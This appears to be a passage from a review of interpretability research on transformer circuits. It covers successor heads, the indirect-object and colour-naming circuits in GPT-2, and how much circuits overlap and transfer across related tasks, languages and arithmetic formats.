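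The group also ran the test in reverse, starting with text that needed an increment. They collected 64 prompts with numbered lists and ablated each head in turn. Head 12.0 had the largest direct effect on the correct answer in all 64.

These findings involve two kinds of reuse. The head increments numerals and months by reading features the two share, so one explanation covers both. Acronyms have no obvious connection to counting, so the same head's role in handling them needs a separate explanation.

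### A circuit for numerals, number words and months

A succession score measures what a head can do with one token, but to continue "2, 3, 4", a model must also detect that the tokens form a sequence and find the last one. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for the whole circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, using sequences of numerals, number words and months. They embedded these in short statements such as "Kyle born in February. Bob born in March", so the model had to pick out the relevant words.

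The score is the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last one shown. Each circuit keeps only the components needed to maintain 80% of the full model's score, found by ablating components one at a time in repeated passes through the model. The circuits contain 14 heads for numerals, 19 for number words and 13 for months. Eight heads are in all three, including 0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1. Removing any one of these four from a circuit lowered the score by more than a quarter on every task.

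Lan and colleagues used attention patterns and outputs to propose a role for each head. Head 4.4 detects neighbouring items that are in order. It linked months in the right order but not numerals in a random order. Head 7.11 moves this information to the end of the text, where head 9.1 attends to the last item and promotes the next one. Head 0.1 has a more general role because it responds to any repeated token, including the wording that the statements repeat.

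They then ran each task with only the components from another task's circuit, replacing the outputs of all other components with values from other inputs. The scores are percentages of the full model's score.

| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Recipient's name | −7% | −16% | −9% |

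The bottom row uses the circuit that Wang's group found for predicting the recipient's name. It had more heads than any of the sequence circuits and kept all 12 MLP blocks, but still scored below zero, so the sequence tasks depend on particular heads. The number-word circuit worked on all three sequence tasks, which makes sense because it includes all but one of the numeral circuit's heads, but the month circuit transferred poorly. The scores above 100% don't mean that the numeral circuit suits months better than the month circuit does, because the method looked for a small circuit that was good enough, and ablation can raise the score by removing heads that work against the right answer.

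Head 9.1 fits the definition of a successor head well for numbers. The test was stricter than the one Gould's group used, because the successor had to be among the head's top five tokens in the whole vocabulary. The head passed on 87% of numerals and 91% of number words. It failed on months. Given "August", it promoted "eighth" and "ninth" but not "September". Yet removing it from the circuits hurt performance more on months (43%) than on numerals (35%) or number words (28%). The model reuses the head for months, but there the head writes a position, which other components presumably turn into the name of a month.

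Lan and colleagues think that MLP 9, in the same layer as head 9.1, does most of the incrementing. They converted the residual stream into predictions at successive layers, and in over 90% of examples for each task, the leading prediction changed from the last item in the sequence to the next one between MLP 8 and MLP 9. Head 9.1 also writes to the stream in that interval, so the timing alone doesn't show which component caused the change. But ablating MLP 9 in the full model lowered the score by 71% to 84%, whereas ablating head 9.1 lowered it by 9% for numerals, 30% for number words and 44% for months. The head matters least for numerals, even though its output looks most like succession there, perhaps because other components can take over.

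In Llama-2 7B the group found a partly similar arrangement. Head 5.25 responds to items in order, as 4.4 does in GPT-2 small, and head 20.17 attends to the last item and promotes the next. A third important head, 16.0, has no clear role. Succession also depended less on a single MLP block, since the model needed most of its MLP blocks for these tasks. The two models therefore resemble each other in the roles of two heads but not in the circuit as a whole.

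The Llama-2 circuits had effects well beyond the original sequences. Each contained roughly 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024 heads. Removing the heads of any one circuit made the model fail on at least 96% of sequences that rose in steps of 1, 2, 3, 10 or 100, and on at least 92% of two-digit sums and subtractions. Removing 100 random heads made it fail on 3% to 28% of the sequences and 20% to 33% of the arithmetic. But without a comparison task that involves no numbers or sequences, it is hard to tell whether these heads are specific to counting or important to the model in general.

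A narrower test removed only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17. On 43 questions of the form "If this month is August, and 9 months pass, what month is it?", this broke 37% of the answers, while removing three random heads broke 13%. However, in preliminary work, the group found more differences than similarities between these circuits and those for decreasing sequences and the alphabet.

### Weak universality and newer models

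Gould and colleagues claim only weak universality, as Chughtai's group defined it. Heads with the same role recur in different model families, and the mod-10 features appeared in Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 Medium. This is enough to show a common principle, but the absence of a successor head in GPT-2 Large counts against strong universality. The heads also differ in ability. Those in the larger Pythia models incremented Roman numerals, which were not in the dataset, but the one in the original Llama-7B incremented them poorly.

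There is less evidence from later models. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) used a similar analysis of the weights to look for 20 relations in six models, including Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. One relation linked each year to the next. In one model, removing the heads that scored highest for this relation cut accuracy on that task from 92% to zero, but on other tasks only from 83% to 79%. Removing random heads left accuracy on the year task at 87%. This is good evidence that the high-scoring heads are specialised, but it covers only one sequence, so it doesn't show whether the same heads increment anything else.

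No study seems to have repeated the succession score on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up, Xu's *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), compared Pythia 1B with two 2024 models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. All three continued sequences of numbers, days, months or ordinals correctly 76% to 81% of the time. In each model, Xu ablated the five heads that attended most selectively to the current token, which is where a successor head should attend when the last item is also the last token. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points in Pythia and 81 in OLMo, but by only 2 in OLMoE. Ablating a set of previous-token heads in OLMoE lowered accuracy by 58 points.

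Xu concludes that the models rely on different circuits. The comparison is weak evidence about successor heads, because it selected heads by their attention and not by what they write. All five OLMo heads were in the first layer, where a head cannot read the output of the first MLP block, so they can't be the kind of successor heads that Gould's group described. Ablating five random heads from that layer also lowered performance by 58 points on average. The top head in Pythia mostly attended to the previous token, and such heads could matter for recognising a sequence regardless of which component does the incrementing. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count, also tracks "successor-like" attention, but explicitly doesn't assume that the heads increment anything.

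Recent evidence about the number features is much better. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that different model families represent numbers with equivalent wave-like patterns, and that these representations are largely interchangeable. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in the embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, including Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The same patterns appeared in word embeddings that predate transformers and in counts of how often each number occurs in text.

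A period-10 pattern is not necessarily a usable mod-10 feature. Fu and colleagues proved that the pattern's strength depends only on how far apart the average vectors for each last digit are. To tell the digits apart, a linear probe also needs numbers that share a last digit to lie close together in the relevant directions. The group trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM had a stronger period-10 pattern, but a probe could not recover the last digit from it at all, while the transformer's probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

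By this stricter test, mod-10 features are still widespread. Probes recovered the last digit almost perfectly in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. This extends what Gould's group found in three models, but it shows only that the information is available to a head, not that any head uses it to count. Fu and colleagues think the features recur because of shared constraints, especially the models' training text. When they replaced each number in that text with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the periodic pattern survived, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

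## One copying circuit used for two tasks

Gould's and Lan's groups each found single heads that work on several kinds of sequence. Merullo and colleagues asked whether a larger group of interdependent heads can also serve more than one task. Their first task was indirect object identification (IOI), the one with Matthew and Robert. Their second, Colored Objects, asks for the colour of one item in a list. The two tasks differ in grammar and subject matter, but both require the model to choose one of the candidates in the text and copy it.

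Wang and colleagues first traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. That model did poorly on Colored Objects, so Merullo's group used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 384 attention heads. They had to trace the IOI circuit again in the larger model before comparing the two tasks.

### How GPT-2 small picks the recipient

Wang's group built its sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the recipient a higher logit than the giver 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. When Robert is the one giving the ring to Matthew, the circuit works as follows:

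1. At the second "Robert", two duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend to the first "Robert". Two induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) attend to the token just after it, with the help of previous-token heads. Both pairs write into the residual stream that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared.
2. At the last token, "to", four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "Robert" and bring this information to the last position.
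3. The information changes the queries of three mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), so that they attend less to "Robert" and more to "Matthew".
4. The mover heads copy the name they attend to, which raises the logit of "Matthew".

After finding these heads by path patching, the group tested each role separately. For the mover heads, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the inhibition heads, they took outputs from sentences with three unrelated names and let these affect only the mover heads' queries. The mover heads then attended more to the first "Robert".

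The inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from altered sentences in which one signal was right and the other was wrong or random. The results roughly fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·T

P is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the name signal is right, 0 if it carries an unrelated name and −1 if it carries the other name. Position matters more than the name. With the right position and an unrelated name, the logit difference was still 2.45. With the right name and the wrong position, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred the giver. This matters for reuse because the position signal doesn't depend on which word is in that position, so the same signal could also work for colours or objects.

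The induction heads in this circuit pass the standard tests on random tokens, but they have an unusual role because the inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to a position. So a head that is important in two tasks may contribute something different to each. The group didn't establish how an induction head produces a position.

The circuit is not a complete account of the task. By itself, it reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Removing all three mover heads from the model lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, removal left a gap of 3.09 between their logit differences, nearly as large as the model's normal logit difference.

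The account did correctly predict a weakness. If the model works by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when the prompt repeats both names. When the group added a sentence that mentioned the recipient again, the model rated the giver as more likely than the recipient 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned the giver instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

### The heads that oppose the answer

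Two more heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the names but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads and guessed that they reduce the model's confidence in case it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied what head 10.7 does in ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a token that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

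When the group removed everything the head does except this behaviour, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. This is unusually good evidence that a component does the same job in many contexts, because it comes from a broad sample of text rather than two or three chosen tasks. In IOI, the mover heads predict "Matthew", which has appeared in the text, so the negative heads suppress it even though it's the right answer.

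Copy suppression also accounts for some of the model's resistance to ablation. When the mover heads are ablated, the two negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the correct answer's score less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation in IOI to these two heads.

### The same roles in GPT-2 Medium

In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang's group found a small set of heads that directly affected the logits. Some of these heads didn't attend to the two names, which suggested a more complex mechanism. Merullo and colleagues traced the circuit further and found heads in all the main roles from GPT-2 Small. The mover heads included 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15, and the inhibition heads were 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13. The model ranked the recipient's name above the other name in all 1,000 of their examples.

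The clearest difference was in the negative mover head, 19.1. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads make the right answer less likely. Head 19.1 also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, but it attends to the second "Robert", so it helps the model answer correctly. Measured by path patching, it had the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head in the model. The heads that influence where it attends are mostly different from those that do so for the ordinary mover heads.

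### Naming the colour of an object

Colored Objects is a simplified version of a task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt gives one worked example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks "What color is the pencil?" Merullo's group generated 1,000 of these prompts from 17 objects and eight colours.

GPT-2 Medium got 49.6% right. It always named one of the three colours in the new list, but often the wrong one. Guessing at random among the three would have scored 33%.

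For path patching, the group paired each prompt with one that asked about a different object in the same list. Like the pair of inputs for IOI, this shows how the model chooses between candidates but reveals little about how it determines what kind of word should come next.

| Stage | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Find the repeat | Duplicate-token and induction heads attend from the second "Robert" to the first, or just after it | Mostly the same heads do this for "pencil" |
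| Guide the mover heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 steer them away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 steer them towards the pencil's colour |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads, including 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5 | Mostly the same heads |
| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1 | Head 19.1 has little effect |

The main difference is in the second stage, where content-gatherer heads attend from the last position back to the question and collect information about which object it concerns. To test this, the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the question, and accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. When they blocked three random heads from the same layers instead, accuracy stayed at 49.9%. Accuracy depended on the word for the object, since blocking attention to only the word "color" didn't lower it.

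Both circuits find a repeated word and use it to decide which candidate to copy. In IOI the repeated word marks the candidate to reject, while in Colored Objects it leads to the one to choose. Merullo and colleagues described the two processes as remarkably similar. Someone who distinguishes choosing from rejecting would call them different algorithms that share several parts.

### How much the circuits overlap

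To measure the overlap, the group took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. The two circuits shared 25 heads. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover head were only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherer heads were only in the Colored Objects circuit. The overlap is therefore 25 out of 32 heads, or 78%.

Merullo's group compared this with two other tasks. One was Greater-Than, from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, attention heads bring the start year to the last position, where the final MLP blocks favour later years. The other task, World Capitals, uses prompts such as "The capital of France is". In GPT-2 Medium, early MLP blocks add information at the position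 of the country, and later heads attend to that position and promote the capital's name.

| Task | Heads | MLP blocks | Heads shared with IOI | Heads shared with Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| World Capitals | 7 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

Merullo and colleagues reported these overlaps as 3/18 (17%) and 4/18 (22%) for Greater-Than, and 4/16 (25%) for World Capitals with either task. We can't compare these percentages directly with the 78% because their denominator is the size of the comparison task's circuit, not the total number of components that appear in either circuit. They also include MLP blocks, which the group left out when it traced the two main circuits. Counting only heads and using the same formula as for the 78% gives overlaps of about 9% to 13%, which makes the contrast larger.

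The shared heads still matter in the comparison tasks. In Greater-Than, three of them are induction heads, which are useful because "17" has already appeared, followed by "32". In World Capitals, four of the seven heads are also mover heads in IOI and Colored Objects. When they attend to "France", they promote "Paris" instead of copying "France", presumably because of what the MLP blocks have added at that position.

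Merullo and colleagues also stated that the Greater-Than and IOI circuits in GPT-2 small share essentially no heads. But the Greater-Than circuit that Hanna's group found includes heads 5.5 and 6.9, the two induction heads in Wang's IOI circuit.

The exact counts depend on which heads researchers include in each circuit. Merullo's group listed head 14.14 among the main mover heads for IOI, but counted it as shared with Greater-Than only for Colored Objects. Including it for both would raise the IOI overlap from three heads to four. Heads 15.14 and 17.4 also contributed to World Capitals, but not enough for the group to include them. The group acknowledged that researchers have no well-defined rule for deciding when a component belongs to a circuit, and treated its figures as a best attempt.

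The more serious problem is that the group chose tasks that already seemed similar. They understood Colored Objects from earlier work, and had noticed that it seemed to need a strategy like the one Wang's group had described. Choosing tasks like this was a reasonable way to find out whether reuse is possible, but it means that 78% isn't an estimate of the overlap between two typical tasks.

The comparison tasks don't fully solve this, because neither requires the model to choose an answer from the text. They show that circuits in GPT-2 Medium don't all overlap heavily, but not how much of the 78% comes merely from both main tasks ending in copying. A task that ends in copying but selects the answer in an unrelated way would be a better test. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its comparison of two tasks with yes-or-no answers,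 which can't separate shared reasoning from shared processing of the answer. Li and Subramani's concern about components that every task needs also applies here.

### Repairing the weaker circuit

Merullo and colleagues also tested their account by intervening in the model. In Colored Objects, the mover heads attend to the listed colours but often favour the wrong one. In IOI, the inhibition heads prevent this kind of mistake. If they could also prevent it in Colored Objects, making them attend to the wrong colours should help the model choose the right one.

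The inhibition heads were normally active in this task, but they attended to all the listed colours and to the answer in the worked example, without favouring the wrong options. They slightly hurt performance, since replacing their outputs with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The negative mover head mostly attended to the first token, which is often a sign that a head is inactive.

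The group then forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention at the last position equally between the two wrong colours. They didn't change the model's weights or any other head's attention pattern directly.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

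The intervention caused no new mistakes. But the gain in accuracy is not very informative by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The result for the negative mover head is especially unsurprising. The head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and the model always picks one of the three listed colours, so pointing the head at the two wrong colours was likely to help whether or not it belongs to a shared circuit.

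The effect on the mover heads is more informative. According to the IOI account, inhibition heads work by changing where the mover heads attend. The intervention reduced the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours by an average of 8.7 percentage points and increased their attention to the right colour by 2.7. It also roughly tripled the mover heads' direct contribution to the right answer. Across the model, the heads whose contributions rose most tended to be those that path patching had already identified as mover heads, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

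The negative mover head can't explain the change in attention because it is in layer 19, too late for its output to affect the main mover heads in layers 15 to 19. Inhibition head 12.3 directly lowers the logits of the colours it attends to, but Merullo's group found this effect too small to explain the gain in accuracy.

This is stronger evidence than the overlap in heads, because two tasks can use the same heads for different purposes or connect them differently. The researchers used their account of one task to predict how a change would affect particular heads in another, and the prediction was right. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works for colours as well as names.

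However, the model doesn't use this connection effectively when it does Colored Objects unaided. The mover heads and the heads that detect repeats contribute causally to both tasks, so they are clear cases of reuse. The inhibition heads could help in both tasks but normally help in only one. The intervention shows what they can do when researchers supply the right signal, but it doesn't show that the model applies a general procedure to both tasks.

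Merullo and colleagues speculated that the signal arrives too late. The content-gatherer heads, which collect information about the object in the question, are in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. There may not be enough layers between them for the model to work out which colours are wrong. If so, a deeper model might be able to use inhibition in this task without help, but the group didn't test this explanation.

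### Inhibition in longer lists

A later paper describes a task where the inhibition heads do seem to get the right signal. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, returned to GPT-2 small and examined how its inhibition heads communicate with mover head 9.9. They split each inhibition head's output-value matrix into a sum of 64 simpler matrices:

W_OV = Σᵢ sᵢ · uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each term reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes along one direction, with strength sᵢ. Only one or two terms in each head closely matched the directions that the mover head reads. Deleting the best-matched term generally lowered the mover head's preference for the right name in IOI by 7% to 14%, but had little effect in head 7.3.

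The group then replaced the output of an inhibition head with a vector along one of these directions. Moving the vector one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. Because the researchers chose the vector, it contained no information about the names in that sentence. This supports Wang's finding that the inhibition signal mainly encodes position.

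In the group's Laundry List task, a prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order and a different kind of sentence, and the model has to supply the missing object. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects without any intervention, as the IOI account predicts. In ordinary web text, they were active mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating something.

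With more than two objects, a single direction could only steer the mover head to the first or last item. A combination of directions from three inhibition heads could also steer it to items in the middle. Setting these directions according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on lists of three objects. On lists of eight, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy on lists of four. At around nine or ten objects, the regions representing different positions became small and broke up, which may be one reason the model performs poorly on long lists.

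These results extend the mechanism from names to lists of objects, but the new task is still similar to IOI because the model has to rule out what it has seen twice and output what remains. The group also designed Laundry List to activate the inhibition heads, and again needed to know the right answer to improve the model's accuracy. The evidence for reuse is therefore stronger across kinds of words than across kinds of problems.

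In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that models have a more flexible way of selecting items from a list. A small number of "filter heads" encode a condition, such as "is a fruit", in their queries. Researchers can extract this condition and apply it to another list, even in a different format or language, and in some cases to a different task. The group also found that in some situations models instead check each item as they read it and store the result with the item, so the presence of filter heads doesn't guarantee that a model relies on them for a given list.

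### Less overlap in larger GPT-2 models

The Colored Objects paper also contains evidence against extending its overlap figure to larger models. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, Merullo and colleagues looked only for heads that directly affect the logits, and compared the ten most important heads for each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

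A list of ten is a strict test in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, because a head could be important for both tasks and still miss one of the lists. The group suggested that larger models have more possible paths from input to output, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads.

They also examined what the top IOI heads did in Colored Objects. In GPT-2 Large, the five shared heads were all mover heads. In GPT-2 XL, four of the ten IOI heads acted as mover heads in both tasks, and a fifth acted as a negative mover head in both. They concluded that the heads' functions stay roughly the same even when the most important heads differ.

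This conclusion is based on about half of the top heads in each model, and only on the last stage of the circuit. The preliminary analysis doesn't show whether the larger models have inhibition heads or content gatherers, or whether these guide the mover heads in the same way. The role "copy the attended token" is also very broad, and both tasks require copying. We also can't assume that roles persist outside the GPT-2 series. Xu found that even the type of attention pattern that matters for IOI differed between three models from other families with about a billion active parameters.

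## Circuits shared by related tasks: string edits, languages and arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks that they already suspected of sharing a strategy. Later studies compare larger groups of tasks with known relationships, such as operations that contain other operations, the same task in two languages, or the same sum in digits and in words. Several report two measures, which often disagree. Jaccard overlap is the number of parts that two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. Cross-task faithfulness, or transfer, is how well one task's circuit performs another task by itself. Lan's group tested transfer with number sequences.

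### Ten string edits in one small model

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols. It has an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the output, unlike the language models discussed so far. Six of its ten operations take a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
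| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The other four take two strings. Append joins them, prepend joins them in the opposite order, and of the last two, one removes the first string and the other removes the second.

The group looked for circuits made of single activations, meaning individual numbers in the output of an attention or feed-forward module. They gave each activation a switch, and trained the switches while keeping the model's weights fixed. An activation with its switch off takes its average value over examples of the same task. The training minimises

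mismatch with the full model's output + λ · number of activations left on

where λ sets how strongly the method favours small circuits. The circuits kept between 13% of the model's activations, for copy, and 39%, for prepend. The group also tried the method on tiny transformers compiled from code, whose circuits they knew in advance, and it recovered every neuron.

Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The overlap was higher, at 0.36 to 0.42, among reverse, swap and shift, which all rearrange the string. Each circuit contains 16% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.09. Chance overlap would be somewhat higher if all the circuits were concentrated in the same modules.

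However, overlap was a poor predictor of what a circuit could do. The next table shows how much of the copy circuit each other circuit contains, and how often it copied a string correctly with the rest of the model turned off.

| Circuit kept | Share of the copy circuit it contains | Accuracy on copy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 42% | 90% |
| Echo | 56% | 83% |
| Swap | 54% | 65% |
| Shift | 55% | 16% |
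| Reverse | 57% | 0% |

The repeat circuit copies best even though it contains the smallest share of the copy circuit, while the reverse circuit contains the largest share and can't copy at all. Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others, but it would be more accurate to say that about half of it is.

Transfer also tended to go one way. The repeat circuit can copy, but the copy circuit never repeated a string correctly. The prepend circuit scored 88% on removing the second string, even though its Jaccard overlap with the circuit for that task was only 0.20. The removal circuit scored 0% on prepend. These results fit the idea that a circuit for a harder operation includes what an easier one needs.

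This reading is uncertain because, when the group ran the reverse circuit on the copy task, they set the activations outside the circuit to their averages from the reverse task. Those averages may themselves cause the model to reverse the string, so the circuit could fail even if it contained everything that copying requires.

The choice of replacement value matters. When the group found and tested circuits by setting activations to zero rather than to averages, the repeat circuit's accuracy on copy fell from 90% to 1%, though the prepend circuit still removed the second string 99% of the time. The two methods also found quite different circuits for the same task. Their copy circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.19, lower than the 0.34 between the copy and reverse circuits found using averages.

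### Joining two circuits

Mondorf's group then combined two circuits by taking their union, which keeps an activation if it belongs to either circuit. They replaced all other activations with their averages from the first task. Because the two tasks have different averages, the order of the circuits could affect the result.

| Circuit kept | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
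| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Union of the two | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The union echoed correctly 78% of the time, although neither circuit could do this alone. Other unions gave smaller gains. The swap and reverse circuits together scored 33% on shift, compared with 7% and 0% separately. The swap and repeat circuits together scored 56% on reverse, compared with 27% and 12% separately.

The experiment doesn't establish that the model builds complex operations out of simple ones. The full model can already echo, so turning more of it back on could restore that ability even if the model doesn't build it from simpler operations. Judging by the sizes of the two circuits and their overlap, their union contains about 28% of the model's activations, nearly twice as many as the echo circuit. A useful control would add the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit.

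The group suggests that adding the reverse circuit shifts the repeat circuit's activations into a region associated with a different task in the model, not that the union runs one operation after the other. This explanation makes the loss of nearly all ability to reverse easier to understand, especially since the replacement values came from the repeat task.

### English and Chinese

Two versions of a task in different languages can require the same steps while sharing almost no words. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) translated the IOI task into Chinese and compared the two versions in the multilingual model BLOOM-560M. The model preferred the recipient's name to the giver's in all the English examples and 95% of the Chinese ones.

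The group first counted how often each attention head made a large contribution to the residual stream across 50 examples in each language. The counts for English and Chinese IOI had a correlation of 0.72. Since some heads are probably active in almost any task, the group also compared English IOI with an unrelated English task, which gave a correlation of 0.48. Head activity was therefore more similar between the two languages on IOI than between the two English tasks, but a fair amount of the similarity isn't specific to IOI.

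The group then used path patching to trace the circuits and Wang's tests to check each head's role. Most heads had the same role in both languages, including those that detect the repeated name, inhibit attention to it and copy the other name. This is better evidence of reuse than the correlation.

They also compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture but no shared training. They found that heads play mostly the same roles in both models, so similar roles can evidently develop without shared text. One clear difference is that GPT-2 small has negative mover heads, whereas CPM has a head that reads directly from the duplicate-token heads and suppresses the repeated name. CPM was also less accurate, at 84.5% compared with 99.5%.

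The second task was one where the languages differ. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", an English speaker must change the verb to "walked", but a Chinese speaker uses the same form again. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, which is better at Chinese than BLOOM, using 62 regular English verbs and their translations. They identified three kinds of components:

- Heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 promote the verb in any form, along with related words. Setting their outputs to zero lowered the right verb's rank among the model's predictions by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese.
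- Heads 19.4 and 19.5 favour past-tense words. Without them, the rank of the right verb in English hardly changed, but the present-tense form rose by an average of 83 places.
- The MLP blocks from layer 20 onwards help to produce the English past tense. Without them, the model preferred the past to the present form 47% of the time instead of 97%, and its top prediction was right 18% of the time instead of 58%. In Chinese, the corresponding figure only fell from 25% to 24%.

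The group concluded that the model uses one largely shared circuit and adds language-specific parts when needed. The results fit this conclusion, but the Chinese version only requires copying the verb, while the English version also requires changing its tense. The extra parts could therefore be specific to the operation rather than the language. An English prompt that needs no tense change would help separate these explanations. The small effect in Chinese is also less informative than it looks, because the model rarely ranked the right verb first to begin with.

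de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, cite a case study of subject-verb agreement by Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) as a further example of circuits that multilingual models reuse across languages.

### Grammar and other skills

If grammatical processes in two languages can share a circuit, different grammatical processes in one language might too. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested a version of this idea from neuroscience. Some researchers argue that the human brain has a language network that responds to grammar and word meaning ("formal" abilities) but not to arithmetic or reasoning about other people's beliefs ("functional" abilities).

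The group chose five formal tasks, including subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender and the plurals of invented words. Their five functional tasks included IOI, Colored Objects, Greater-Than and naming a country's capital. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen-2, Mistral and OLMo. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to estimate the effect of each edge, which is a connection from one component to another. Each circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovers 85% of the full model's performance. Average circuit size ranged from 0.7% of the model's edges for subject-verb agreement to 3% for Colored Objects.

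The formal circuits overlapped with each other only slightly more than with the functional ones. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. If the models had a single language network, the difference should have been much larger. Both overlaps are low but well above chance, since two random circuits with 2% of the edges each would overlap by about 0.01. The only tasks with very similar circuits were naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, at 0.43. The circuits for IOI, Colored Objects and tracking the contents of boxes had an average overlap of 0.27, which agrees with Merullo's finding that the first two tasks are related. This figure can't be compared directly with Merullo's 78%, because Merullo counted whole attention heads in a different model.

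The transfer tests gave slightly different results. A score of 1 means a circuit does another task as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the corrupted input. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the groups, depending on the direction. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits could do them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The separation became clearer when they repeated the analysis with circuits made of whole components and of single neurons.

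In the journal version, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) conclude that the formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, although not every task needs all of them. The preprint said only that shared mechanisms may exist. The clustering supports a relative difference between the groups, but a typical transfer score of about 0.1 means that one formal task's circuit lacks most of what another formal task needs.

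*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) used more tightly controlled tasks to separate the effect of the skill from that of the words. It used the same method to find circuits in Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and three sizes of Qwen3. One task was to calculate 2 * 1 + 3, another was to calculate "two times one plus three", and a third was to write the first expression in words without calculating it.

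The two calculation circuits were relatively similar, even though one task used symbols and the other words. The writing-out circuit was not especially similar to the circuit for calculating in symbols, although both tasks had the same expression as input. So the circuits depended more on what the model had to do than on its input. The grouping of tasks was also fairly stable across the five models. Average agreement between pairs of models was 0.45 to 0.63, depending on the number of groups, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

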